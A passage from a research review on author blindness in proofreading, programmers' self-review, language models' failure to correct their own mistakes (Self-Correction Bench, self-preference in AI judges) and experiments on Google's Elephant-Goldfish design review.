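| 2019, second experiment, same day | 85.4 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 88.8 |

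In the first experiment, authors did slightly better than outsiders on the day they wrote and slightly worse a week later. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance, and both were the opposite of what Burgoyne had predicted. The authors' clearest advantage was in spotting real words in the wrong place. They found 89 percent of these errors, while outsiders found 80 percent.

The eye tracker recorded the skimming that Daneman and Stainton's account predicts. People reading their own essays paused on the text 661 times on average, compared with 777 for people reading someone else's, and their eyes made longer jumps. Pausing more was weakly correlated with finding more errors. People reading their own work looked less closely at the page but still found at least as many errors, presumably because knowing what they had meant to write made up for it.

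Burgoyne suggests that his students were familiar with their essays but not overfamiliar, since he had told them to write quickly and not to worry about style. But he took those instructions from the 1993 experiment, so they can't explain why the earlier students did so much worse. The earlier students had 30 minutes to write instead of 20, which might have helped them remember the text better.

The second experiment tested this explanation by having students memorize the text. Those who had memorized their own essay found 6 percentage points fewer of the errors than those who had studied someone else's, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Burgoyne considers the pattern broadly consistent with his predictions and attributes the lack of significance to small groups. In the comparison without memorizing, which is closest to ordinary life, writers and outsiders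 differed by 0.2 percentage points.

The 1993 finding therefore looks fragile. It rests on groups of ten, and if their scores varied as much as those of Burgoyne's students, the 13-point gap is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Burgoyne calculated that his first experiment had a 98 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but only a 59 percent chance of detecting one half that size. So ordinary authors are unlikely to have a large disadvantage when proofreading their own work, but he could easily have missed a small one. Someone who has rewritten a report ten times may also know it far better than any of these students knew their essays.

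These experiments are also limited as tests of author blindness because the researchers planted the errors. Burgoyne's experimenter removed the students' own mistakes before planting errors. An author who reads "student like" knows it should be "life", so he only has to notice the error. Real authors must also find errors they made because they were wrong about something.

### Programmers reviewing their own code

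Programmers who review their own code are looking for errors they made themselves. Vallespir and Nichols report how long engineers in a course took to remove defects and what share of those defects the engineers found by themselves. The course teaches the Personal Software Process, in which engineers log when they introduced and removed each defect.

The engineer should take a break of between an hour and a day before reviewing. Vallespir and Nichols think that someone who waits much longer may forget what the code was supposed to do. The engineer then prints the program and checks it against a personal list based on defects found in his or her earlier work, reading the whole program once for each item and looking only for that item. Vallespir and Nichols also recommend reading no more than 200 lines of code an hour, so slow reading may account for part of the results. The course exercises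 fit into an afternoon, so any breaks were probably closer to an hour than a day.

On average, the engineers found 53 percent of their design defects in design review and 62 percent of their coding defects in code review. These figures come from the last three of eight exercises, when the engineers had learned the full routine. Like Fagan's 82 percent, they overstate recall, because the total includes only defects found by the end of unit testing. If unit tests catch half of the defects that reach them, as Vallespir and Nichols assume, the shares fall to 42.5 and 51 percent. Vallespir and Nichols also cite an industry estimate that unit tests catch only about 30 percent, which would lower the shares to roughly 33 and 41 percent. The 30 percent estimate is plausible here because the engineers often ran only the minimum set of tests.

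Even by the lowest of these figures, authors can find a substantial part of their own errors. Whether someone else would have found more is unknown, because only the author read each program. Fagan's figures aren't comparable, since they come from whole teams reading different programs. A fair test would give the same program to its author and to an equally able colleague, with the same time and equally good checklists. If the colleague found more of the defects, that would support author blindness; if the author did, it would mean that knowing the program is an advantage. A personal checklist complicates the comparison, since one tailored to the author's habits would suit a colleague less well.

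The data also cannot separate the effect of the break from that of the checklist, because there was no group without them.

The first review missed about 47 percent of the known design defects, and what happened to these is more informative. The engineers next wrote code from the faulty design and then reviewed that code, which took them through the same ideas twice more, but they found only about 40 percent of the defects they had missed. More than half were found only when a unit test failed. Some of these were no doubt hard for anyone to see, but others may have survived because the engineer was sure that the design was right.

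### Overlooked slips and false beliefs

The term "author blindness" covers two different reasons an author can miss an error. One is an overlooked slip, as when a programmer knows that a loop should run ten times, types 11 by accident and doesn't notice it when rereading. He would recognize the mistake at once if he saw the line on its own or in a colleague's program.

Suppose a programmer wrongly believes that a list's first item has the number 1, when the programming language counts from 0. He writes a loop based on this belief and reviews it against the same belief, so he can read the code with full attention and still approve it. He would approve the same mistake in a colleague's program, so his failure to notice it doesn't depend on who wrote the code.

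A break, a printout or a change of typeface might expose the slip, because each makes the author look again at what is on the page. Looking again does not correct the false belief. The author needs a failed test, the language's documentation or another reader who knows the belief is wrong.

Hacker and colleagues (1994), in *Text Revision*, used a method that can separate these causes. People tried to detect spelling, grammar and meaning errors in a text in one session, and to correct the same errors in workbook-style exercises in another. Someone who missed an error in the text but corrected it in the exercise knew the right form and had overlooked the error. Someone who failed at both probably didn't know the right form. The exercise works much like an oracle location in the experiments on models. Plumb and colleagues (1994), in *Error-Correction in Text*, also set out to test whether people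 leave errors uncorrected because they lack knowledge or for some other reason.

According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Hacker and colleagues found that people detected and corrected spelling errors more accurately than errors of meaning. Since errors of meaning were also harder to correct, careless reading probably doesn't explain every one that people missed. To correct such an error, a reader has to work out what the text was supposed to say. Authors usually know this already, which may be why Burgoyne's students did so well on wrong words in their own essays. That knowledge wouldn't help if the intended meaning was itself mistaken.

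Readers may also share the beliefs that lead others into error. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* (2023) compares the errors that young readers overlook with those they make themselves in a grammar quiz and those common in their age group. Whether readers noticed an error seemed to depend on how common it was and how closely it sounded like the correct form. The two tend to go together, so it is hard to tell which matters more. If frequency matters more, a classmate would be a poor choice to check for common mistakes, which most need a second reader.

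None of these experiments compares how well authors and outsiders find errors caused by the author's false beliefs, although a well-informed outsider should help most with those. The proofreading results provide little evidence about such errors, and the programmers' logs mix them with slips.

For a model, the two causes need different remedies. Fresh-context review might help with errors that the model would recognize elsewhere, but the model would still have any false beliefs it learned in training. Cross-model review could help with those too, if the second model did not learn the same ones. Experimenters can also separate authorship from the error itself more cleanly than they can with people, by showing a model the same mistake either as its own or as the user's, as Self-Correction Bench does.

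## Self-Correction Bench: the same mistake shown as the model's own or as the user's

A chatbot's input is one long text, with markers showing where each user message and each model reply begins. An experimenter can write the start of a reply and let the model continue as if it had written those words itself. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) used this to show models the same mistake either in their own reply or in the user's message.

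In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. In one version, the user asks the question and the model's reply already reads "The answer is 3." The model ends its turn without adding anything. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies that this is incorrect and that 1 + 1 equals 2. Since the model can correct the mistake in the user's message, missing knowledge cannot explain why it leaves the same mistake in its own reply.

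Tsui built three sets of questions. The first has 286 trivial ones, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 grade-school maths problems, with solutions that each contain a mistake inserted by GPT-4.1. The third has 448 harder maths problems with real mistakes by language models. A model succeeds if it reaches the right answer despite the mistake. Nobody asks it to check anything, so the test measures whether it corrects the mistake unprompted, which is a different task from a review.

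### The blind-spot measure

Tsui compares the two success rates as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (success with errors in the model's own turn ÷ success with the same errors in the user's message)

If a model corrects 20 percent of errors when they appear in its own turn and 80 percent when the same errors appear in the user's message, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75 percent. A model that does equally well in both cases has a blind spot of zero. The measure doesn't show how good a model is overall, since a model that corrects 5 percent in its own turn and 20 percent in the user's message also has a blind spot of 75 percent.

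Tsui tested 14 open models that either had no training in long reasoning or had their reasoning mode switched off. The average blind spot was 64.5 percent. The table gives the models' average success rates, including for a third version in which Tsui added "Wait" after the mistake.

| Questions | Error in the user's message (% success) | Error in the model's own turn | Own turn, followed by "Wait" |
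|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| Grade-school maths | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Results varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98 percent of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4 percent. Its blind spot was largest on the trivial questions, where it corrected 99.7 percent of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7 percent of those in its own turn. Tsui found a similar gap with traces from BIG-Bench Mistake. On the object-tracking puzzles, Qwen3-14B succeeded 99.6 percent of the time when the faulty reasoning was in the user's message and 9.6 percent when it was in the model's own turn.

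The two versions differ both in the apparent author and in how strongly they call for a response. A user's message calls for a reply, but the model can end its own turn, which is the obvious thing to do after "The answer is 3." Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these two influences and therefore attributes the effect to "conversational role" rather than authorship.

### "Wait", training data and the role direction

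Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently could correct most of these mistakes once something made them continue. Because every example in the benchmark contains an error, the result doesn't show how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for a model submit polished text, and people who compare answers prefer it, so the model rarely sees a writer make a mistake and correct it. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several collections of training examples. The typical example had none in five collections for ordinary chat models, compared with 170 in OpenThoughts3, a collection of traces written by reasoning models.

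To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 traces that included corrections. Its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. The model improved on maths problems even though more than 98 percent of the traces had nothing to do with maths, so it had probably picked up a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical knowledge. The 76 percent figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the model also got worse at correcting the user. On grade-school problems, its success rate rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent for errors in its own turn but fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent for errors in the user's message.

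Tsui also looked for the difference inside two small models. As a model reads text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, its activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last word of the mistake, averaged them for each version, and subtracted one average from the other to get the *conversational-role direction*. Shifting the activations along this direction, toward the "user" side, made the models correct more of the mistakes in their own turn. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school problems, the success rate rose from 1.9 percent to 31.4 percent at the strongest setting, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8 percent. How the model represents who is speaking therefore partly affects whether it corrects a mistake, though the shift closed less than half of the gap to 65.2 percent. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work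 some other way.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical theory of the blind spot in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat a model's own error as a disturbance in its activations that grows or shrinks as the model continues, and they derive a blind spot whenever the disturbance doesn't die away. Their proof assumes that a user's error enters differently, as fixed text in the prompt. But in Tsui's experiment, the experimenter supplied both errors as fixed text, so that difference is absent. They also give a formula for how strong a cue such as "Wait" must be, but it applies only where disturbances die away, and there the theory predicts no blind spot.

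### Errors the models really made

People quote the 64.5 percent far more readily than another result in the same paper. Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves, without any planting, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases. (The blind-spot formula is no use here, because these are errors the models had already left uncorrected, so their success in their own turn is zero by definition.)

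Qwen2.5-7B shows how large the contrast can be. With the error in the user's message, it corrected 90 percent of the planted grade-school mistakes and 58 percent of the mistakes in the harder set, but only 6 percent of its own. Some of its own errors came from very hard competition problems. Leaving those out raises the figure to 12.5 percent, so difficulty explains only a small part of the gap. Nor are artificial mistakes the whole explanation, since the mistakes in the harder set were also genuine. Qwen2.5-7B just hadn't made them. (For Llama 3.1 8B the difference is smaller, 18 percent on the harder set against 10 percent of its own errors.)

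A model usually gets a problem right if it knows how to do it, so its real errors are concentrated in problems it doesn't know how to do. Planted errors can fall anywhere, including on sums the model can easily do. They can show that a model sometimes fails to use what it knows, which was Tsui's purpose, but they greatly exaggerate how many real errors it could fix by using that knowledge. Proofreading experiments with planted typing errors have the same weakness.

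Presenting a mistake as the user's instead of the model's own can change how the model responds, but it adds no facts, so it cannot correct a false belief. If a small model made 100 errors like those in Tsui's test and then saw them presented as the user's, it would leave about 90 to 95 uncorrected.

The model may correct some of those 5 or 10 errors by luck rather than because of the label, just as some of PaLM 2's restarts from random steps succeeded by luck. But a model that fails to correct the user's version may still know enough to do so. Tsui therefore treats the figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model knew enough to catch. All three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so it is unknown whether the share is larger for stronger models.

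### Moving a claim out of the model's own reasoning

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model says that a claim is wrong, which is closer to what a reviewer does. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept the cases where the model carried on without objecting. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or a note in the system's memory.

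In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the new labels significantly increased how often the model named the claim and rejected it. These increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 17 percent of the false claims in maths problems when they appeared only in its own reasoning, 43 percent when a copy came from the user and 70 percent when it came from memory. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B's rejection rate rose from 0 to 93 percent when the copy came from the user. Each combination had only 30 cases, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

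Part of the gain comes from pointing at the claim. Copying it in brackets or with a plain tag, without giving it a new source, raised Qwen's rate from 17 percent to between 33 and 40 percent. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning made little difference. The source label therefore matters, but the researchers still had to know which claim to copy, which amounts to supplying an oracle location. Chen's team accepts that finding the claim remains unsolved.

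Relabelling did not significantly change the models' final answers. Before relabelling, Qwen already got 77 percent of the maths problems right and Llama 70 percent, because they often worked out the correct value without mentioning the false one. With the memory label, Llama rejected 87 percent of the false claims, but only 57 percent of its final answers were right. The drop from 70 percent could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. Relabelling made models report errors they had often already worked around. This still matters to anyone who reads the reasoning, because the false step stays there uncorrected if the model does not mention it.

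Qwen adopted a false claim 83 percent of the time when it came from its own reasoning, but only 3 percent of the time when it came from memory. Just one sentence telling Qwen to treat the memory as true and not verify it removed most of this protection, raising the rate for memory to 70 percent.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a similar effect with code that models had written themselves. A model wrote a patch, a small change meant to fix a known bug, and then rated its correctness from 0 to 10. When the model saw the patch in a user's message in a new conversation, a patch that passed the tests had a 99 percent chance of outscoring one that failed. This fell to 92 percent when the model rated the patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89 percent when it gave the rating in the same reply as the patch.

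The main reason was that the models judged faulty patches more leniently. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, which supports Tsui's caution about the word "authorship", because the position of the work in the conversation matters more than a statement about who wrote it. The result also suggests that relabelling may have a larger effect than Tsui's 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Khullar's models only had to judge the code, whereas Tsui's had to produce the right answer, and a model may recognize a bad patch without being able to write a good one.

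### Preferring one's own wrong answers without a label

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels are the whole problem. They collected wrong answers from six fairly small models that answer questions about medical images, such as what a scan shows or which side of the body a finding is on. They then had every model judge them in a new conversation, with no indication of where each answer came from.

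All six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of the other models. Jin's team adjusted for some models approving nearly everything and for some wrong answers being more convincing than others. After that adjustment, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, depending on the model. The odds are the chance that a model accepts an answer divided by the chance that it rejects it. A model that accepts 60 percent of other models' wrong answers, which is odds of 1.5, would accept 78 percent of comparable wrong answers of its own at an odds ratio of 2.3, and 93 percent at 8.5.

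The likely reason is that the model makes the same mistake again when it checks. Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier answers. When the earlier answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79 percent of the time. A model that misreads a shadow on a scan will probably misread it again, so its earlier answer looks correct. Changing the label would not fix this false-belief form of author blindness.

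After five rounds in which a model checked and revised its answers using its own verdicts as feedback, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the question set, were still wrong and the checker had approved them. At most 6 percent of the initially wrong answers had become right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent.

Jin's team then designed a narrower check. The model produces a rival answer, names a visible detail that would distinguish it from the original, and looks for that detail in the image without seeing either answer. This cut the share of wrong answers that the models accepted from about 73 percent to 40 percent. But the team's averages imply that the models also rejected more of the right answers, 38 percent compared with 16 percent before.

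Models also favour their own work when they judge and rank several answers, a tendency called *self-preference*. *Who Judges Matters*, a 2026 paper on panels of AI judges, warns in its review of earlier work that some of this preference may be deserved, because a strong model's own answer may be the best one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, without knowing which answer it had written. Showing the models' names made the bias about 8 percent smaller.

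A model judging answers can favor the kind of text it would write, even when it can't identify which answer is its own. One explanation in the research is that models score text higher when it is predictable to them, and a model's own text is predictable to it almost by definition. This is a problem when a model reviews its own work, because an answer that follows from its own mistake will also be predictable to it.

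### Flaws that models recognize when asked

Some real errors don't reflect a false belief. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) had models write code for tasks where security matters, then checked it with a solver, a program that can prove a flaw exists by finding an input that triggers it. In a typical case, the code reserves memory for *n* numbers by multiplying *n* by the size of one number. If *n* is large enough, the result overflows and wraps round to a small value, so the program reserves too little memory and later writes past the end of it.

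Blain and Noiseux gave 89 pieces of code with proven flaws back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (79 percent) as vulnerable. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o caught 12 of 18 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 of 19. The models evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but did not apply it when writing the code. Reminding them to write secure code lowered the share of flawed programs only from 64.8 to 60.8 percent.

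This looks far better than the 4.3 to 10.8 percent in Tsui's test, but the tasks differ in ways that favour the code reviewers. The prompt told them what kind of problem to look for, and they did not have to produce a correct program. The flaws were also of well-known types that security guides describe at length. Blain and Noiseux gave the models only flawed code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100 percent. They also founded the company whose tool found the flaws, although that matters less for the self-review test, where a solver had proved each one. The experiment suggests that a direct question can bring out knowledge that a model failed to use, but it cannot show how many false alarms such a question would cause.

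### Reasoning models

Most current models write a long private trace before they answer, and training rewards them when the final answer is right. On planted errors, this largely removes the blind spot. Tsui found that reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. With errors in its own turn, Qwen3-14B's average success rate was 12 percent with reasoning off and 84 percent with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the rate to 87 percent. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 rejected every false claim under every label, so relabelling could not improve its result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B already rejected 77 percent in its own reasoning.

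Models have corrected real errors less often than planted ones. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes in the traces of several reasoning models. On grade-school problems, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases even though the mistake had carried through to the end of the trace. When traces without planted mistakes ended in a wrong result, the same models gave the right final answer only about 7 to 11 percent of the time. This comparison somewhat understates how well the models correct real errors, because it leaves out those they noticed and fixed while still reasoning, but the remaining errors are the ones a reviewer has to find.

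More reasoning also doesn't reliably make a model a stricter judge of its own work. Khullar and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. *FoE* (2026) reports that reasoning models remove very few of their errors by reflecting. When the researchers inserted a hint that something was wrong, the models sometimes made what the paper calls a "fake correction", in which they changed the wording but continued with the same faulty logic.

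Tsui's test is hard to repeat on the leading models of late 2026 because most companies do not let outsiders write the start of a model's reply. Outsiders can still ask one of these models to review its own finished work in a new conversation, then compare that review with one from the original conversation.

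## Reviewing a design with and without the conversation that produced it

Before a coding assistant writes any code, a developer may discuss the plan at length with a model and have it write up the result as a design document. A reviewer can then read the document with or without the conversation. Google's Elephant-Goldfish workflow relies on reviewers who have not seen the conversation. A November 2026 experiment measured what such reviewers miss.

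### The elephant and the goldfish

Dave Rensin described the method in *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* (2026). He argues that models now produce more code than people can easily read, so the design document matters more than the code. The "elephant" is a long session in which a developer and a model work out the plan and write the document, and that session holds all the background and decisions. A "goldfish" is a new session with no memory of the first. The developer gives it only the document, and if it cannot understand the plan, the document needs more detail.

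In October 2026, Google released a plugin that automates the method. Thousands of its employees use the plugin every day, according to Google's *Introducing the Elephant-Goldfish Model plugin* (2026). The model first interviews the developer and debates the options, under a rule that nobody writes code yet. They then draft the document together, down to the list of files to change. Goldfish sessions review it in three ways:

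1. One goldfish reads the document and explains the design back to the elephant. If its summary is inaccurate, the document is ambiguous.
2. Several goldfish act as hostile reviewers and look for edge cases, hidden dependencies and gaps in the logic. The elephant session deals with their criticisms.
3. A last goldfish decides whether the document is ready, which requires every file path, data structure and function signature to be there.

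The summary in the first check does the same job as the paraphrase in an IBM inspection.

Google argues for using goldfish on the grounds that they share no "blind spots" with the designer. The project's website, *Elephant-Goldfish Model*, illustrates this with a plan for opening a student study space that includes the sentence "We keep the Friday rule." Someone who took part in the discussion knows the rule and may not notice that the plan never explains it, but a newcomer has to ask what the rule is.

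A reviewer that hasn't seen the conversation can catch gaps that come from it, but not false beliefs that come from training. It also cannot know what the developer and the original AI agreed on.

### Sixty seconds or five minutes

Suppose a developer wants pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design document says five minutes. A "goldfish", a reviewer who hasn't seen the conversation behind the design, can read the document carefully, explain exactly when a command expires, and still approve the wrong design. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) gives this example and tests how much reviewers lose by not seeing the conversation.

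Farrag took 47 design documents from public software projects and had a model plant nine defects in each, three of each kind:

- *Omitted decisions.* The document leaves out something the developer and the model had decided. The chat design still requires a log of events, for instance, but the decision to turn off disk writes during tests has gone.
- *Conflicts with the agreement.* The document contradicts a requirement that appears only in the conversation, such as the 60-second timeout.
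- *Visible defects.* The document contains a contradiction, a wrong fact or a missing failure case that a reader can find without outside information. The chat design mentions ten events and lists twelve.

A separate model session then wrote a conversation of about 2,000 words for each document. Each decision or requirement behind the first two kinds of defect came up once in the conversation. Seven or eight other agreements, which the document got right, also came up once each, so a reviewer could not treat every agreement as a sign of an error.

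Both main reviewers were new sessions of Anthropic's Opus model. They received the same request, which named the kinds of defect to look for, but only one also received the conversation, presented as its own earlier exchange. Each reviewed every document three times, so each had 423 chances to find each kind of defect. Three models judged whether a finding matched a planted defect. Farrag tested these judges by mixing in fake defects, and they wrongly credited 26 out of 2,256.

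| Reviewer | Omitted decisions found (%) | Conflicts with the agreement | Visible defects | All defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader with the conversation | 94.8 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 93.5 |
| One reader with the document only | 62.4 | 0.2 | 88.4 | 50.4 |
| Google's full review, document only | 53.9 | 1.4 | 79.4 | 44.9 |

Farrag excluded any conflict that trial reviewers could detect from the document alone, so the 0.2 percent only confirms that the selection worked. The 98.3 percent is more useful because it means the model almost always noticed a broken agreement when it could read the agreement.

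Farrag did not filter the omitted decisions in this way, and many of them left clues. A reader unaware of the decision about disk writes may still ask how the tests avoid filling the disk. Of the 141 omitted decisions, the reader without the conversation found 79 in all three readings and 43 in none. When two readings had missed an omission, a third found it in only 11 of 140 cases, while a reader with the conversation found it in 121.

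Real drafting conversations can be much longer than 2,000 words. For 15 of the documents, Farrag lengthened the conversation to around 10,000 words, and the informed reader still found 92 percent of the omitted decisions. But the scripted conversations stated every agreement explicitly. In a real session, a developer may reverse a decision an hour later, or the decision may be recorded only in a tool's output.

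### Whether knowing the history makes a reader careless

The reader with the conversation found 370 of the 423 visible defects, nearly as many as the 374 found by the reader without it. If models were subject to author blindness, which Daneman and Stainton believed comes from people knowing a text too well, the reader with the conversation should have missed noticeably more.

A small difference can also mean that a test was too weak to detect a larger one. Farrag therefore decided in advance to call the two readers equivalent only if the plausible range for the difference stayed within 15 percentage points either way. The range ran from 2.9 points in favour of having the conversation to 4.5 points against it. Fifteen points is a generous margin, but the result would also have passed with a margin of five. Even at the unfavourable end of the range, a reader with the conversation would miss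 about one more visible defect in every seven documents, but found roughly one more omitted decision in every document.

This is good evidence that knowing the history does not generally make a reviewer worse. It is much weaker evidence about authorship, because the reviewer had written neither the design nor the conversation and was only led to believe the conversation was its own. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found in code ratings depended largely on real authorship. When they placed another model's patches in Claude Sonnet 4's previous turn, it still rated a working patch above a faulty one 99 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for patches a model had written itself. Farrag's reviewer was in much the same position as Claude Sonnet 4, so his test could easily have missed a bias that depends on real authorship. A direct test would compare the original drafting session's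 review of its own document with a review by a new session given a copy of the same conversation.

The defects were also planted, as in the proofreading experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model finds its own mistakes. Farrag included 11 older documents with real problems that developers had later corrected. The reader with the conversation flagged three of these and the reader without it flagged four. Eleven cases are far too few to compare the two readers, and these conversations contained no extra information. But detection fell from about 88 percent for planted defects to about a third for real ones, which suggests that the real ones were much harder to find.

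### Giving a code reviewer the author's working record

For code, the equivalent of the conversation is the record that an AI agent leaves as it works: its messages, the commands it ran and the results of its tests. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether a reviewer benefits from this record. Three models each attempted 113 programming tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed their code using two different tools, which gave six combinations. The measure was how many of 882 known problems the reviews found. (A model had identified these problems beforehand by comparing the code with reference solutions, which the reviewers never saw.)

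Access to the full record raised average recall from 23.0 to 25.9 percent, but only four of the six combinations improved. The reviewers opened only about a tenth of the record. They did better when the record was easier to use. Recall was 29.0 percent with just the messages, and it reached 30.4 percent when the reviewer first wrote a list of questions that each cited specific events in the record.

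In one case from the experiment, the record of the conversation helped a reviewer find a defect. An agent was adding a feature to a program that converts data from one form to another. It wrote in a message that it would build a separate route for the feature and that developers' own conversion rules would still apply there. The reviewer, who had read this message, tested the claim and found that the new route ignored the rules. The defect was in the code either way, but the reviewer knew where to look because of the message.

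Part of the gain may come simply from knowing the task, since the reviewers without the record also had no description of it and had to guess what the user had asked for. They still found problems that informed reviewers missed. In one combination, 71 problems appeared in both reviews, 58 only in the review that used the list of questions, and 28 only in the review without the record. These 28 do not prove that having less information helps, because two runs of the same reviewer would also differ somewhat. But replacing the uninformed reviewer with an informed one loses some findings as well as gaining others.

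### Clear documents and faithful documents

A team can check whether a stranger could build the right thing from a design document and whether the document matches what was agreed. A reviewer who hasn't seen the conversation is suited to the first check because they have only the document to rely on. Someone who remembers a rule from the conversation may fill in a gap in the document without noticing. The second check requires the conversation or some other record of the decisions. A sentence can pass one check and fail the other, as when the document clearly specifies a five-minute timeout but the agreed timeout was different.

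Farrag warns that readers can easily mistake a fluent summary for evidence that the document is faithful. In Google's workflow, the goldfish gives its summary to the elephant, which has the conversation, and either the elephant or the developer might notice the five minutes. Farrag ran the plugin on finished documents without an elephant or a developer, so his results do not measure how often they would catch such an error.

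He also looked at the published instructions of eight tools for planning software with AI. Seven describe a review step. Four require a fresh session for it, but only two explicitly give the reviewer the original requirements.

The reviewer might not need the whole conversation if someone has kept a shorter record of decisions. Abdo and Brom (2026) study a process like this in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*. The model interviews the user and writes a decision record, then a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and the user approves each before the next begins. A reviewing session compares each new document with the one it is based on. If the decision record sets a timeout of 60 seconds and the specification sets five minutes, the reviewer can see the conflict, but not if the timeout was left out of the decision record.

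The reviewer's instructions describe "no defect found" as the usual answer, but across four projects, the first review of 15 out of 20 documents reported a problem serious enough to block progress. Abdo and Brom ran all the projects themselves and had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the reviews improved the work.

### Five stages or one reader

The version of Google's plugin that Farrag tested has five review stages: a general review, the comprehension check, a technical critique, a second general review and the readiness check. The plugin then merges the stage reports into one list for the developer. Farrag compared this with a single reader. Both used Opus and were given only the document.

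Google's five-stage review found 44.9 percent of the planted defects, and the single reader found 50.4 percent. Google's review typically took 9 minutes, and the single reader took 1.8. Correcting for the judges' errors widened the gap in recall to 7.8 points. It grew to 11.2 points when Farrag left out the conflicts with the agreement, which neither could detect. With an earlier version of the judges' instructions, the gap was only 3.9 points and could have been due to chance. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that Google's review finds fewer defects, and nothing in it suggests that Google's review finds more.

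The single reader's prompt named the kinds of defect to look for, but this probably didn't give it an unfair advantage, because a later run with a generic request gave a similar result. A better reason for caution is that Farrag gave the plugin's reviewers no related code to read, although the plugin can provide it. Reviewers whose job is to check whether a design fits the existing code therefore had nothing to check it against.

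Three separate readings by the single reader together found 54.4 percent of the defects and still took less time than the five stages. They found 51 defects that Google's review missed, and missed 11 that it found, nine of which were omitted decisions. But someone has to read about 69 findings per document from the three readings, before duplicates are removed, compared with 21 in Google's merged report. A single reading gave 23 on average, so the two extra readings added about 46 findings per document and uncovered one more planted defect in roughly every three documents. Some of the other findings may have been real problems that nobody had planted, but Farrag did not assess them.

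Merging shortens the list, but it also loses findings. When Farrag counted the stage reports together with the final report, the recall of Google's review rose from 44.9 to 52.0 percent. About 30 planted defects seemed to be in a stage report but not in the list that reaches the developer. Some of these were probably false matches, because more text gives the judges more chances to see a match. The number of fake defects they credited also rose, from 11 to 24 out of 282. A rough correction leaves about 20 defects lost in the merge. Even if the merge had lost nothing, the five stages would have found only about as much as one reader.

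Human inspection meetings can drop findings too, and a similar design for code review has also failed to beat a simpler one. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) tested a system in which 18 model reviewers each look at one aspect of a code change and another model call filters and summarizes their comments. A single model with all 18 sets of instructions in one prompt did about as well or better. The test used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and rated the quality of the comments instead of counting known defects, so we can't tell whether the summary step caused this result.

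Farrag recommends that future tests store each finding with its evidence and a note of what happened to it. A developer could use the same record to check what the merged report left out.

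## The Lucent experiment: more reviewers and more sessions

Google's five-stage review found no more planted defects than a single reader did. Researchers got a similar result with human reviewers in the 1990s at Lucent, a telephone equipment maker. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports that one release of the company's telephone-switch software could require about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants. The researchers wanted to know how many participants an inspection needed.

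### Seven ways to inspect a compiler

The experiment ran for 18 months on a real product, a compiler for the programmers of Lucent's telephone switch. (A compiler translates code into a form a machine can run.) Six developers wrote it, and they and five colleagues from other projects made up a pool of 11 experienced reviewers. Whenever a piece of code was ready, usually about 300 lines, Siy chose the reviewers at random and also set three conditions at random:

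- The team had one, two or four reviewers besides the author.
- Either one team inspected the code or two teams did so in separate sessions.
- If there were two teams, the author either had to repair the first team's findings before the second team started, or had to leave the code alone until both had finished.

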